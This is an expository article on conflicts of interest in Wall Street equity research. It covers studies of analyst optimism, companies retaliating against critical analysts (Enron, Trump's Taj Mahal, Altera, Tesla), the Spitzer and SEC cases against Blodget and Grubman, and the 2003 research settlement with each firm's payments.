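A bank that lends to a company may see information that the public does not, and it has its own money at risk. *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues, 2011) examined how analysts at such banks used this advantage. For each company and year from 1993 to 2004, the paper scored the analysts' earnings forecasts from 0 (least accurate) to 100 (most accurate).

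After a bank made a loan, its analyst scored about two points higher on accuracy than comparable analysts. Before the loan, the analyst had been no more accurate than the others. But the analyst's ratings and long-term growth forecasts were too favorable both before and after the loan, so information from the loan can't have been the original reason for the optimism.

The difference in ratings was small. About 29.8 percent of lending banks' ratings were more favorable than the company's median, compared with 28.2 percent of other analysts' ratings. Still, the optimism seems unwarranted. Shares that lending banks' analysts upgraded to a buy earned no unusual return, while other analysts' upgrades of the same companies were profitable. The lending banks' downgrades to sell preceded unusually poor returns, perhaps because their analysts downgraded a borrower only when the case was very clear.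 Ergungor and colleagues concluded that these analysts used their better information where readers could easily check the result, and were willing to be too optimistic elsewhere.

### How the pressure reached the analyst

In March 1999, the Wall Street Journal reported that an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney had downgraded the insurer Conseco to neutral and cut the price target from $36 to $32. According to people close to Salomon, Conseco's chief executive called the head of research and threatened to withhold business unless the analyst recanted. Salomon had helped manage more than $7 billion of Conseco's securities offerings the year before, but it had no part in the company's first two offerings of 1999. Dechow and colleagues cite this as one of several such reports.

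Whether favorable ratings won banks business is less clear. In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* (2006), Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm examined 16,625 US share and bond offerings from December 1993 to June 2002. They found no evidence that aggressive ratings or upgrades improved a bank's chance of winning the work, after controlling for its reputation, its existing relationships and its analysts' career concerns. This doesn't rule out a penalty for less favorable ratings. If every serious contender already rates a company a buy, a bank may gain nothing by being more enthusiastic but could still lose the deal by rating the company a hold.

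The pressure reached analysts through their bonuses. Michaely and Womack report that these could be two to four times as large for analysts who contributed to underwriting. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011) studied pay records from a large investment bank and found that analysts earned more if they contributed to banking business or ranked among Institutional Investor's stars. The researchers found no evidence that more accurate earnings forecasts raised an analyst's pay, although inaccurate analysts were more likely to leave.

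Optimism also helped analysts get promoted. Hong and Kubik (2003) followed analysts' moves between brokerage firms and found that accurate forecasters tended to move to more prestigious firms. Among analysts of similar accuracy, the more optimistic ones were more likely to make such a move. Optimism helped more when analysts covered companies their own employer had underwritten.

### Trading commissions

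Trading commissions, unlike banking fees, can explain why firms with no banking business would prefer optimistic analysts. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) compared analysts at firms that funded research in different ways and concluded that the wish to generate trades, rather than underwriting, drove the optimism. They also reported that brokerages without an investment bank usually rewarded analysts solely on the trading volume in the stocks they covered.

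*Broker Trading Volume* (Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar, 2019) tested the commission motive with data on 18 large brokers from 2011 to 2015. When an analyst's earnings forecast was more optimistic than others, the analyst's employer handled a larger share of the trading in that stock over the following days. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised the broker's share by 1.1 percent of its average level, so a broker that normally handled 5 percent of the trading would handle about 5.06 percent. The same move in forecast accuracy raised the share by 1.3 percent of its average.

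Brokers therefore had a commercial reason to want accurate analysts as well as optimistic ones, but optimism takes less work than accuracy. Analysts whose optimistic forecasts attracted more trading in one year became more optimistic the next, and Lehmer and colleagues found no similar adjustment in accuracy. Analysts who brought in little trading were also more likely to end up at a smaller or less prestigious firm.

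These data postdate the 2002 and 2003 reforms, so they can't show how strong the commission motive was during the boom. They do suggest that removing bankers from research would leave this reason for optimism in place.

### Institutional investors and competing analysts

Institutional investors can punish an analyst whose research misled them, because they vote in the Institutional Investor rankings that affect analysts' pay and decide which brokers receive their commissions. In another paper, Ljungqvist and co-authors found that an analyst's rating of a company, relative to other analysts' ratings, was more favorable when the analyst's employer had a stronger banking relationship with the company and less favorable when institutions owned more of its shares.

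This protection had limits. Large traders discounted affiliated ratings in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, but Dechow and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that investors took analysts' growth forecasts at face value when pricing shares after offerings. A share price can stay too high even when some investors recognize that a report is biased, particularly if betting against the shares is expensive.

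Competition between analysts also restrains optimism, but its effect is hard to measure because analysts choose which companies to cover. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) avoided this problem by studying mergers between brokerage firms. When two firms that both covered a company merged, they usually kept only one analyst on it, so the company lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. The remaining analysts' forecasts became more optimistic than those for similar companies that the mergers had not affected. The effect was strongest for companies that few analysts had covered, where losing one could reduce competition the most.

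## Companies that shut out critical analysts

Institutional investors and rival analysts give an analyst reasons to be honest, but the company under review can discourage criticism by punishing the analyst or the analyst's employer. In a freeze-out, a company refuses to speak with or take questions from an analyst whose work it dislikes. Some companies have gone further, causing an analyst's employer to lose business or threatening to sue it.

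### How a company punishes an analyst

In the mildest form of punishment, executives stop returning a critical analyst's calls, cancel meetings or leave the analyst out of company events. Companies also decide who may ask questions on earnings calls, the telephone conferences where executives discuss quarterly results. In February 2003 the chief executive of Fresh Del Monte Produce asked Heather Jones of BB&T Capital Markets, who had downgraded the company, not to ask any questions. "You are covering us without our will," he told her, according to a transcript that Francis and colleagues quote.

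A company can also punish the analyst's employer. Brokers host conferences and arrange private meetings where their clients can question executives, and the company can decline to send anyone. It can complain to the analyst's boss, threaten a lawsuit, or give its next share offering to another bank. The analyst's colleagues then have a reason to want a more favorable report.

In a 1990s survey that Francis and colleagues cite, about a third of company managers said they would respond to a sell rating by talking to the analyst less and excluding the analyst's employer from future banking business. Some might not have followed through, but they had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to retaliate.

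### Enron and John Olson

John Olson covered energy companies for Merrill Lynch and had long been skeptical of Enron, the Houston energy trader. In early 1998 he rated its stock neutral for the near term but positive for the long term. That spring the credit-rating agency Moody's was considering downgrading Enron's debt, and Enron decided to sell $750 million of new shares to prevent that. Because it feared leaks, Enron asked only Merrill for advice, and Merrill's bankers expected to lead the offering.

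Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, phoned Merrill's bankers to tell them that Merrill would have no part in Enron's offering, even as a junior manager. He said that research was the only reason, and that Enron wanted Merrill to know how "viscerally" Enron's senior managers felt about the bank's coverage. Two of the bankers, Rick Gordon and Schuyler Tilney, described the call in a memo to Merrill's president, Herbert Allison, dated April 18, 1998. Senator Mark Dayton read the memo out at a U.S. Senate hearing in July 2002. Every bank that did win part of the offering rated Enron a buy, according to the memo as CNN/Money (2002) reported it.

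The bankers asked Allison to intervene. He contacted Enron's managers, including its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, and got Merrill back into the deal, according to The Irish Times' *Merrill Lynch replaced analyst sceptical of Enron*. Olson had not changed his rating. He left Merrill in August, and in November his successor, Donato Eassey, rated Enron "accumulate", Merrill's term for a weaker buy recommendation. In January 1999 Tilney wrote to Allison that Enron's animosity seemed to have faded. Enron had just given Merrill two new assignments, which Tilney expected to earn $45 million to $50 million in fees.

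Merrill denied any connection between Olson's departure and his work on Enron. Kelly Martin, the executive who testified for the firm, said it had reorganized its energy research and put similar companies under one analyst. Olson said this explanation was "entirely news to me" (Oppel, 2002, *Senator Says Merrill Lynch Helped Enron 'Cook Books'*). He would not discuss whether he had lost his job because of Enron's complaints, citing the terms of his severance agreement.

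Merrill Lynch (2002) made a better argument in a written statement to the senators. Olson kept his neutral rating until he left, and in October 1998, at his new firm, he rated Enron "accumulate", a month before Eassey gave it the same rating. This makes it harder to claim that Merrill sold Enron a better rating, since the analyst Enron disliked had already reached the same one. The argument doesn't explain why Olson had to leave, and the memos don't record what Allison promised Lay.

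Merrill also argued that Enron was too small a client to be worth corrupting its research for. Enron's banking fees averaged $8.2 million a year from 1997 to 2001, about 0.2 percent of Merrill's total. *Statement of Senator Carl Levin, Chairman* (Levin, 2002) put all of Enron's fees over those five years at about $43 million, less than Tilney had expected from two deals. But Merrill's bankers described Enron as one of the most important relationships of their Houston office, so it could have been very important to the people who complained to Merrill's president, despite its small share of the firm's business.

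Olson was also helping to sell the shares. Before the 1998 offering he phoned institutional investors about it, and Tilney sent Fastow the list of calls. Martin testified that banks routinely shared such lists, and that companies commonly considered research coverage when they chose a bank. Levin called Olson's role "peddling stock", and Olson conceded to Oppel that the description was fair, though he doubted that any investor had expected a warm endorsement from him.

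In June 2001 Olson, by then at the Houston firm Sanders Morris Harris, told a magazine that Enron was not very forthcoming about how it made money. Lay sent Olson's boss a copy of the article with a handwritten note complaining that Olson had misjudged Enron for more than a decade and was "still wrong", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Consistently Right About Enron*. This time Olson kept his job. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

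### A casino, a chipmaker and a carmaker

Marvin Roffman analyzed casinos for Janney Montgomery Scott, a Philadelphia brokerage. In March 1990 the Wall Street Journal quoted his doubts about the Trump Taj Mahal, a casino Donald Trump was about to open in Atlantic City. Roffman questioned whether it could take in the $1 million a day it needed to cover its interest and operating costs.

Roffman recalled in MPR News' *The analyst who gambled and took on Trump* (2016) that Trump faxed Janney, threatening a major lawsuit unless the firm fired Roffman or apologized publicly. Roffman signed an apology his boss had written. When Trump wanted it changed to predict that the Taj would succeed, Roffman refused, and Janney fired him. The firm maintained that it fired him for retracting the apology, not for his criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brokerage Told to Pay Fired Analyst $750,000*.

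Within about a year, Trump had missed an interest payment on another casino and agreed with creditors to put the Taj into bankruptcy. A New York Stock Exchange arbitration panel ordered Janney to pay Roffman $750,000, a quarter of what he had asked for, and gave no reasons. Roffman also sued Trump for defamation and for interfering with his employment. In December 1990, the judge refused to dismiss the first count of that suit (Bechtle, 1990, *Roffman v. Trump*). The two men settled confidentially the following June, so no court decided whether Trump had acted unlawfully.

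In July 2005 Tad LaFountain of Wells Fargo Securities, who rated the California chipmaker Altera a sell, stopped covering the company and publicly explained why. Altera's executives had told him that they would not take his calls, let him ask questions on conference calls or give him the information he needed. *An Analyst Receives a Time Out* (Chapple, 2005), citing the New York Times, reports that Altera's chief financial officer, Nathan Sarkisian, defended this by saying that helping LaFountain was not in shareholders' interest.

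Two days after LaFountain stopped covering the stock, Sarkisian apologized to him in a press release and called the decision to freeze him out an error. Sarkisian denied that the sell rating had been the cause. He said the dispute was over Altera's share buybacks, on which the company had spent $1.5 billion since 1996. LaFountain had argued that Altera was buying shares at high prices and handing them to employees at low ones. If Sarkisian's account is right, Altera froze out an analyst for criticizing its buybacks, which is hardly better for shareholders than doing so over a sell rating.

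LaFountain's openness was unusual, because an analyst who complains in public risks similar treatment from other companies. The known cases are therefore probably unrepresentative. They come from analysts who had already lost the job or given up on the company, and from documents that investigators demanded. They would not include an analyst who softened a report to avoid a freeze-out.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly dismissed questions from two analysts on the company's earnings call of May 2, 2018. When Toni Sacconaghi of Sanford C. Bernstein asked how much capital Tesla would need for the rest of the year, Musk cut him off with "Boring bonehead questions are not cool" (Korosec 2018, *Elon Musk Was Weirder Than Usual on Tesla's Earnings Call*). Joseph Spak of RBC Capital Markets then asked about reservations for the Model 3 car. Musk called the questions dry and turned to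 the host of a YouTube channel, whom Tesla had invited to speak for individual investors.

Tesla's shares fell more than 5 percent the next day. Musk conceded that it had been "foolish" to ignore the questions, but he also wrote that the two analysts were trying to justify a bet against Tesla, according to Fox Business' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk doubles down on 'bonehead' remark*. However, both analysts rated the stock the equivalent of a hold, as Fortune (2018) pointed out. Because investors could hear Musk avoid a question about cash, they could draw their own conclusions, which would not have been possible if he had privately ignored an analyst's phone call.

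### Who gets to ask a question

Transcripts of earnings calls let researchers check whether critics speak less often across many companies, not just a few notorious ones. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, did this with US calls held after Regulation FD took effect. Analysts who rated a company more favorably were more likely to ask a question on its call, and those who downgraded it tended to lose access on its calls.

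According to Mayew, analysts care about being able to ask questions, even though everyone on the call hears the answers, because an answer can be worth more to the analyst who asked. Suppose an analyst has spent weeks estimating what a packaging company will pay for plastic next year, and asks when its supply contracts expire. Everyone hears the date, but only the analyst with the estimate can use it to improve an earnings forecast. An analyst who can't ask has to hope that someone else asks the same question.

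The transcripts don't show which analysts tried to ask a question but were not called on. Analysts with a low opinion of a company may speak less because they have lost interest in it and stopped trying to ask questions, particularly if their clients have sold the shares. Looking at downgrades helps because it compares the same analyst before and after a change of view, rather than different analysts who may always have differed in how much they talk. But an analyst may lose interest in a company at the same time as downgrading it. A record of everyone who tried to ask a question would show whether companies were passing over critical analysts, but companies do not publish one.

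### Whether critics lose information

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, reasoned that an analyst who gets more private help from management should forecast earnings more accurately than other analysts of the same company, and one who gets less should forecast less accurately. To look for this effect, they compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after a new rating, using about 20,000 ratings from September 1993 to June 2002.

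Analysts who upgraded a stock improved more as forecasters than those who downgraded it, so the critics did not necessarily get worse. In an invented example, an analyst ranked tenth of twenty might rise to sixth after an upgrade but only to ninth after a downgrade.

Differences in effort could produce the same result. An analyst who has just told clients to buy a stock will probably watch it closely, while one who has told them to sell may turn to other companies. But Chen and Matsumoto found the difference before Regulation FD restricted private disclosure in October 2000 and no statistical evidence of it afterward, according to the University of Washington (2006). This counts against the effort explanation, because a disclosure rule should not have made analysts more diligent about stocks they disliked. However, the study had only about 20 months of data after the rule, so it may have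 missed a smaller effect.

Huang, Willis and Zang found instead that analysts became more accurate after issuing unfavorable reports. Their data ended in 1997, before Regulation FD, so the rule cannot explain the disagreement. The two studies measured unfavorable opinions and later accuracy differently, and neither could observe what managers told analysts privately. The evidence that critical analysts lose information is therefore weaker than the evidence that they ask fewer questions.

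Regulation FD may also have changed how companies discriminate among analysts without ending the discrimination. Companies can no longer privately give a favored analyst an important number, but they can still choose that analyst's question on a public call. This would explain why Mayew found discrimination after October 2000 and Chen and Matsumoto did not.

### Companies that call on their admirers

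A company may avoid critics to punish them, but it may also have something to hide. In *Casting Conference Calls*, Cohen, Lou and Malloy found that companies that called disproportionately on bullish analysts later had more negative earnings surprises and more often had to restate their past earnings. These companies also tended to have higher discretionary accruals, the parts of reported earnings that depend most on managers' judgment.

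Their shares also did worse. A portfolio that bet against companies that favor bullish analysts and bought companies that do not would have earned up to 1.49 percent a month more than its risks explain, or almost 18 percent a year. That is the highest of several estimates, not a typical one. The pattern was similar in Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

An earlier version of the paper, *Playing Favorites*, describes a call that the packaging company Sealed Air held in April 2007. Eleven analysts covered the company, but only a select few took part. Several joked with the chief executive and praised the past quarter without pressing him on the next one. One analyst had published her concerns before the call, which presumably gave the chief executive time to prepare his answers.

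Bullish analysts could dominate the calls of companies in trouble even if executives took questions in the order they came. When a company's prospects are getting worse, the analysts who recommended it have the most to explain to their clients and may be the most eager to ask questions, while skeptics who have already said what they think may not bother. But the link with accruals makes deliberate selection by the company more plausible, because managers who have used aggressive accounting have the most to fear from a well-informed question.

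The cause matters less to an investor. Share prices apparently did not reflect the warning at the time of the call. Anyone could have compared the list of speakers with their published ratings, but few investors seem to have done so.

### What the law forbids

When Janney fired Roffman and Merrill parted with Olson, no industry rule addressed this kind of retaliation. Since 2003, US rules have forbidden a firm's investment bankers to retaliate, or threaten to retaliate, against its analysts over an unfavorable report. Rule 2241 later extended the ban to the firm's other employees. If an executive like Fastow called about a report today, the bank's staff could not lawfully punish the analyst for it.

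These rules apply to brokers, and no comparable US rule forbids an ordinary company to stop talking to a critical analyst. Regulation FD restricts what a company may tell some people before others, but it does not require the company to speak to anyone. Under that regulation, a company may answer routine questions from thirty analysts and ignore another, as long as it tells none of the thirty anything important that is not public.

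Regulators considered closing this gap. According to Francis and colleagues, in April 2003 the SEC asked the New York Stock Exchange, NASDAQ and the American Stock Exchange, which set conditions for the companies they list, to think about rules against companies pressuring analysts. After the Altera affair, Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the SEC, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, replied that the staff was considering "several possible solutions", according to Compliance Week. The SEC also reportedly asked for records of Altera's dealings with analysts. *Analysts and Soft Research* (2005), a post on a securities-law blog, argued that there was no legal basis for a case because companies do not have to answer everyone who calls.

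An analyst can still sue under ordinary law, as Roffman did. But a defamation claim requires a damaging statement, and an interference claim requires some action against the analyst's job. If an executive simply stops returning calls, the analyst has very little basis for either claim.

### Voluntary guidelines and the shortage of time

*Best Practice Guidelines Governing Analyst/Corporate Issuer Relations*, a voluntary code, covers most of the tactics described above. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, wrote it with the National Investor Relations Institute (NIRI), which represents the company staff who deal with investors. Under the code, companies must not discriminate among analysts because of their opinions, deny or threaten to deny access to influence research, or apply pressure through other business relationships. Analysts must not bias their reports or threaten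 to use their ratings to improve their standing with a company.

Neither organization explicitly requires compliance with the guidelines, but members who break them may face discipline if their own organization's code has similar provisions. A chief executive who belongs to neither organization can't be disciplined this way. *The Company Doth Protest Too Much, Methinks* (CFA Institute, 2011) reported that the institute's members still prepared for retaliation when they disagreed with a company, and that a company could avoid being blatant by shutting an analyst out gradually.

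Companies answer that executives have a business to run and cannot talk to everyone. An Altera spokeswoman pointed out that 31 analysts covered the company. An hour with each of them after every quarter's results would have taken its chief financial officer 124 hours a year, or about three working weeks. On a public call, half an hour of questions at four minutes each leaves room for seven or eight analysts, so most of the 31 would not get to ask one, however fairly the company chose.

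The guidelines accept this argument. They recommend that companies write down who gets what kind of access, disclose the policy and apply it consistently. A shortage of time can justify shorter conversations, or a rotation in which each analyst asks a question every few quarters, but it is a poor reason to exclude one critic. By the same calculation, ignoring LaFountain would have saved Altera four hours a year, and Sarkisian did not give lack of time as the reason.

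A written policy still leaves room for favoritism. The guidelines suggest criteria such as an analyst's experience, the size of their client base and the quality of their earlier research. Considering client base favors analysts at large brokers. Quality is a matter of judgment, and a company judging research about itself may rate critical work poorly. Lay, for example, thought Olson had been wrong for ten years.

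## The New York investigation of Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney

Studies of ratings and returns can show that analysts were too favorable to their employers' clients, but not whether the analysts knew it. The evidence on whether they knew began with a complaint by Debases Kanjilal, a pediatrician in Queens. He said his Merrill Lynch broker had urged him to hold shares in the internet company InfoSpace at $60, and he ended up selling them at $11. In March 2001 his lawyer filed an arbitration claim accusing Merrill's star internet analyst, Henry Blodget, of fraudulently promoting the bank's clients. That claim led directly to an investigation by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, according to Tech Insider's *How Corrupt Is Wall Street?* (2002).

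On April 8, 2002, Spitzer's office filed an affidavit by Eric Dinallo, the head of its investment protection bureau. The affidavit quoted dozens of internal messages in which Merrill's analysts disparaged stocks they were recommending. A year later the SEC filed complaints against Blodget and Jack Grubman, the telecommunications analyst at Salomon Smith Barney. The complaints compared such messages with the published reports. These are prosecutors' documents, and no court tried the allegations in them.

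### A law that does not require intent

Spitzer relied on the Martin Act, New York's law against securities fraud. An investor suing under the main federal antifraud rule has to show that the defendant misstated or left out something important, intended to defraud, and caused a loss to someone who relied on it in buying or selling a security. The Martin Act requires no sale of stock and no proof of intent, reliance or damages, according to Dinallo's affidavit, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Merrill Lynch & Co., Inc. Research Reports Securities Litigation*.

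Spitzer therefore had to show that Merrill's research was misleading, but not that anyone had meant to mislead. The act also let him ask a court to make Merrill's employees testify and hand over documents while he was still investigating. Merrill complained that it had no chance to contest the allegations before he made them public.

### Published ratings and private opinions

Merrill gave each stock two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the next twelve months and one for the longer term. A 1 (buy) meant the analyst expected the price to rise more than 20 percent, a 2 (accumulate) meant 10 to 20 percent, and a 3 (neutral) meant a move of no more than 10 percent either way. A 4 or 5 meant the analyst expected the price to fall. Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or 5 from 1999 through 2001, according to the SEC's *Complaint* against him. A junior analyst told one client that the scale ran from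 1 to 5, "but we don't cover anything below a 3."

Merrill gave InfoSpace its top rating, 1-1, from January until December 11, 2000, while the share price fell from $140 to less than $14. On July 11 Blodget published a report that repeated the rating. Two days later he told a colleague that the stock was a "powder keg". On October 20 the stock traded at around $20, and Merrill's price target was still $100. That day Blodget asked the analyst who had taken over coverage of InfoSpace to "rip this piece of junk off whatever list it's on."

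Merrill hoped to win LifeMinders, an online marketing company, as a banking client. On December 4, 2000, with the stock at $4, Blodget called it a "POS", a vulgar abbreviation for junk. On December 21, he again rated it 2-1 (accumulate for the coming year, buy for the longer term).

The SEC accused Blodget of fraud over only one company, GoTo.com, which sold advertising in internet search results. The SEC treated his reports on InfoSpace, LifeMinders and four other companies as breaches of industry rules. Merrill began covering GoTo on January 11, 2001, when it rated the company 3-1 and predicted it would be "a survivor". When an institutional client asked Blodget the same day what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees, he replied "nothin".

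GoTo's shares then more than doubled, from about $10 to $23.90 on May 22. A study of returns would have counted the January report as a success, and perhaps as too cautious. The SEC alleged that Blodget had not believed what he published, and data on returns could not have shown that.

### Bankers' part in ratings and pay

Merrill started covering GoTo in connection with a banking assignment to raise money for the company's European subsidiary. Merrill's policy forbade analysts to tell bankers or the company about a rating before publication, but a junior analyst discussed GoTo's rating with both. The analyst argued for a less favorable long-term rating, 3-2, and told Blodget, "we are losing people money and I don't like it."

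One banker had said that the analysts were independent and that a 3-2 rating was fine. By January, Merrill's research managers also wanted a 3-2. Another banker then wrote that the plan had been to publish a 3-1 once the stock reached $10, and that nobody was interested in starting at 3-2. The stock passed $10 the following week, and Merrill published the 3-1.

On May 25 GoTo told Merrill that it was leaning toward another bank for its next share offering. A few hours later an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade. Blodget called it "beautiful" and added an obscenity about the company. Merrill published the downgrade on June 6, the day GoTo named its underwriters without including Merrill. The draft gave the high share price as the reason, but the shares were slightly cheaper on May 25 than when Merrill had recommended them earlier that week.

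Banking work also counted toward analysts' pay. In November 2000 Merrill's research managers asked every stock analyst to list their contributions to investment banking that year. Blodget cited more than 52 completed or potential deals and estimated that the deals his group had worked on brought in about $115 million in twelve months. He earned $12 million in 2000, according to Indymedia UK's *Merrill Lynch to Pay $100 Million to Settle Analyst Charges* (2002).

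According to Dinallo's affidavit, quoted in Moss Gilmore's *Rise and Fall of a Rock Star*, Blodget once threatened to start rating stocks "like we see them", whatever the consequences for Merrill's other business. Dinallo attributed the threat to a lack of clear guidance from Blodget's managers on how to resolve the conflict.

### Merrill's settlement

Merrill at first called Spitzer's conclusions "just plain wrong". On April 26 its chief executive, David Komansky, apologized and said the emails fell far short of the firm's professional standards, as CNN/Money reported. On May 21 Merrill agreed to pay $100 million, less than Blodget estimated his group's deals had earned in a single year. New York received $48 million and the other states shared the rest, according to CNN (2002).

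Merrill also agreed to stop linking analysts' pay to investment banking and to accept an outside monitor for a year. It apologized but admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement left investors to seek compensation through arbitration. According to an order from the Idaho Department of Finance (2002), it ended the case before the court had made any findings of fact. Spitzer therefore never had to prove his reading of the emails.

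### Grubman's telecom ratings

Spitzer had already demanded Grubman's papers from Salomon, which belonged to Citigroup. The SEC's *Complaint* against Grubman says that Salomon earned more than $790 million in banking fees between 1999 and 2001 from the companies he covered, and paid him more than $48 million for those years. Salomon led six telecom IPOs in that time, and Grubman began coverage of all six companies with a buy rating. His group never rated a stock a sell, and usually stopped covering a company rather than rate it below neutral.

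For 2000, Salomon's bankers ranked Grubman first among all its analysts, while the brokers who served individual investors ranked him last. In a January 2001 email, Grubman wrote that when the head of research brought this up, he responded by asking whether Sanford Weill, Citigroup's chairman, liked the trading commissions and banking revenue.

In April 2001 Winstar, a telephone company that Grubman covered, went bankrupt. He wrote that six similar companies "must not remain buys". Salomon's head of investment banking phoned and told him not to downgrade them, because downgrades would anger the companies and hurt the banking business. Grubman cut his price targets but kept the buy ratings for another two to six months. That June he told the head of US stock research that he had wanted to downgrade most of the bank's clients but "got huge pushback from banking."

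The firms that SEC staff examined in 2001 had said their bankers had no authority to stop a downgrade, but by Grubman's account a phone call was enough to stop one.

Focal Communications, a small telephone company, had paid Salomon $11.8 million in fees. On February 21, 2001, Grubman's group at Salomon repeated its buy rating on Focal and set a target of $30, about twice the share price. Focal complained about the report anyway. Grubman told two bankers that if he heard any more from the company, he would give it the "proper rating", which he said was a 4 (underperform), "not even 3". The SEC charged him with fraud over this report, another on Focal and three on Metromedia Fiber Networks, also a banking client.

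### The AT&T upgrade

Grubman had rated AT&T neutral since 1995, and its managers complained about him to Weill, much as Enron had complained to Merrill about John Olson. Weill sat on AT&T's board, and AT&T's chief executive sat on Citigroup's. In late 1998 or early 1999 Weill asked Grubman to "take a fresh look" at the company.

On November 5, 1999, Grubman sent Weill a memo titled "AT&T and 92nd Street Y". It described his progress on AT&T and asked for help getting his children into the 92nd Street Y's very selective preschool in New York. Later that month he raised AT&T from neutral to buy. In December Weill phoned a member of the Y's board. The school admitted the children in March 2000, and Citigroup later pledged it $1 million.

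Meanwhile, AT&T was choosing banks for a share offering by its wireless business. It based 55 percent of its scoring on the banks' analysts and gave Grubman the highest possible mark. Salomon became one of the lead underwriters and earned $63 million. By the end of October 2000, Grubman had lowered his rating on AT&T back to neutral.

The complaint supports the dates and payments with documents, but Grubman's motive is harder to establish. In January 2001 he told a friend by email that winning the offering was not why he had upgraded AT&T. He wrote that he had used Weill to get his children into the preschool, and that Weill had needed the vote of AT&T's chief executive in a power struggle on Citigroup's board. The SEC quoted this message but did not itself allege that Weill wanted the upgrade to get that vote.

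Grubman may have been boasting in his email to a friend. His published report ran to 36 pages, rested mainly on the economics of AT&T's cable business, and came after months of meetings with the company. He could have honestly changed his mind and still enjoyed the favors. Over the upgrade, the SEC accused him of breaking industry rules by hiding his conflict of interest from investors, not of fraud. It could show that violation without knowing his real reason for the upgrade.

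Both analysts settled on April 28, 2003, the day regulators announced the industry-wide settlement, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC (2003) and the industry's regulators permanently barred Blodget from the securities industry and required him to pay $4 million. Grubman received the same bar and had to pay $15 million, according to a second SEC (2003) announcement. Salomon had paid him more than four times that amount since 1999, at least $67.5 million including severance.

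### How much the emails prove

Merrill argued that Spitzer had taken a limited number of emails out of context and that each was only one piece of a continuing conversation, according to Out-Law News. The InfoSpace messages partly support this. Blodget wrote "piece of junk" after reading a news story about the company's annual report. Later that morning he heard that the report was not so bad, and wrote that he would still like to cut the price target to about $30. The shares were at around $20, so a $30 target would have justified a buy rating on Merrill's scale.

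Context does much less to excuse Grubman's message about Focal, because he named the rating he thought correct on the same day that his group published a different one.

The emails cannot show how often analysts privately disagreed with their ratings. Spitzer said they were "not isolated incidents" (AccessWDUN, 2002), but his office had gathered about 30,000 documents and had reason to quote the most damaging. Nobody published a count of the messages in which analysts privately agreed with their ratings.

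Investors who later sued over 24/7 Media, an internet advertising company, could cite only two emails about it, although Merrill had published about 44 reports on it. One email was a vulgar remark about the company's software, which Merrill's reports had already warned readers about. Investors in another Merrill client, Interliant, had no emails about their company. Analysts presumably don't write down every doubt, so these low counts do not show that the other reports were sincere. The lack of 4 and 5 ratings is better evidence of a general practice, because it covers every internet stock Blodget rated, not just examples a prosecutor selected.

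### The investors who sued

Within weeks of Spitzer's filing, investors brought about 140 suits over Merrill's research on 27 companies. Judge Milton Pollack took the 24/7 and Interliant cases first and dismissed both in 2003. The investors argued that false ratings had inflated the market price, but they did not claim to have read Merrill's reports or to have been its customers. Pollack called them high-risk speculators who wanted "cost-free speculators' insurance", and held that the bursting of the bubble had caused their losses. He also ruled that they had sued too late, because the press had been writing about analysts' conflicts for years.

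In *Lentell v. Merrill Lynch & Co. Inc.* (2005), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that last point. It reasoned that a conflict of interest creates an opportunity for fraud but is not evidence of it, so general articles about conflicts had not started the limitations period. The court upheld the dismissal only because the investors had not adequately alleged that the false ratings caused their losses. It assumed for the purpose of the appeal that the ratings were insincere, so its ruling did not clear Merrill's research.

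Suppose an investor pays $50 for a share that would have cost $45 without a false buy rating, and the share falls to $1 when all internet stocks crash. Under the court's rule, the investor must allege, in addition to the $5 overpayment, either that the price fell because the market learned the rating was false or that the rating had concealed the risk that caused the fall. Merrill's reports had given both companies its highest risk grade. 24/7's shares had fallen to 53 cents by the end of 2000, more than 15 months before Spitzer released the emails, so its shareholders had very little left to lose by the time the emails came out.

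## The 2003 settlement: its terms and its end in 2025

The emails Spitzer obtained came from Merrill Lynch, but regulators then investigated other large banks and made similar allegations against all of them. The SEC alleged that bankers at ten firms improperly influenced analysts from about mid-1999 until mid-2001 or later, and that none of the firms properly supervised its research. The firms settled on April 28, 2003, without admitting or denying the allegations.

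Only Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB), Merrill and Salomon faced the most serious charge, publishing fraudulent research. Regulators accused five more firms of publishing exaggerated or unfounded research. J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley faced neither charge, but regulators accused them and three other firms of making undisclosed payments for research.

### How much each bank paid

The ten firms agreed to pay $1,387.5 million. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners, a San Francisco investment bank, settled related charges in August 2004, which brought the total to almost $1.5 billion. The table gives each firm's payments in millions of dollars. Disgorgement is money that a firm earned through the alleged misconduct and gives up.

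| Firm | Penalty | Disgorgement | Independent research | Investor education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon Smith Barney | 150 | 150 | 75 | 25 | 400 |
| CSFB | 75 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Merrill Lynch | 100 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 200 |
| Morgan Stanley | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 125 |
| Goldman Sachs | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Bear Stearns, J.P. Morgan, Lehman, UBS (each) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
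| Piper Jaffray | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| **The ten firms of 2003** | **487.5** | **387.5** | **432.5** | **80** | **1,387.5** |
| Deutsche Bank (2004) | 32.5 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 87.5 |
| Thomas Weisel Partners (2004) | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Merrill had already agreed in 2002 to pay its $100 million penalty to the states. The other nine firms paid half of their penalties and disgorgement, or $387.5 million, into funds for customers who had bought certain shares through them, and the other half to the states. The research money paid for reports from independent firms, and the banks had to offer these reports to their customers free for five years.

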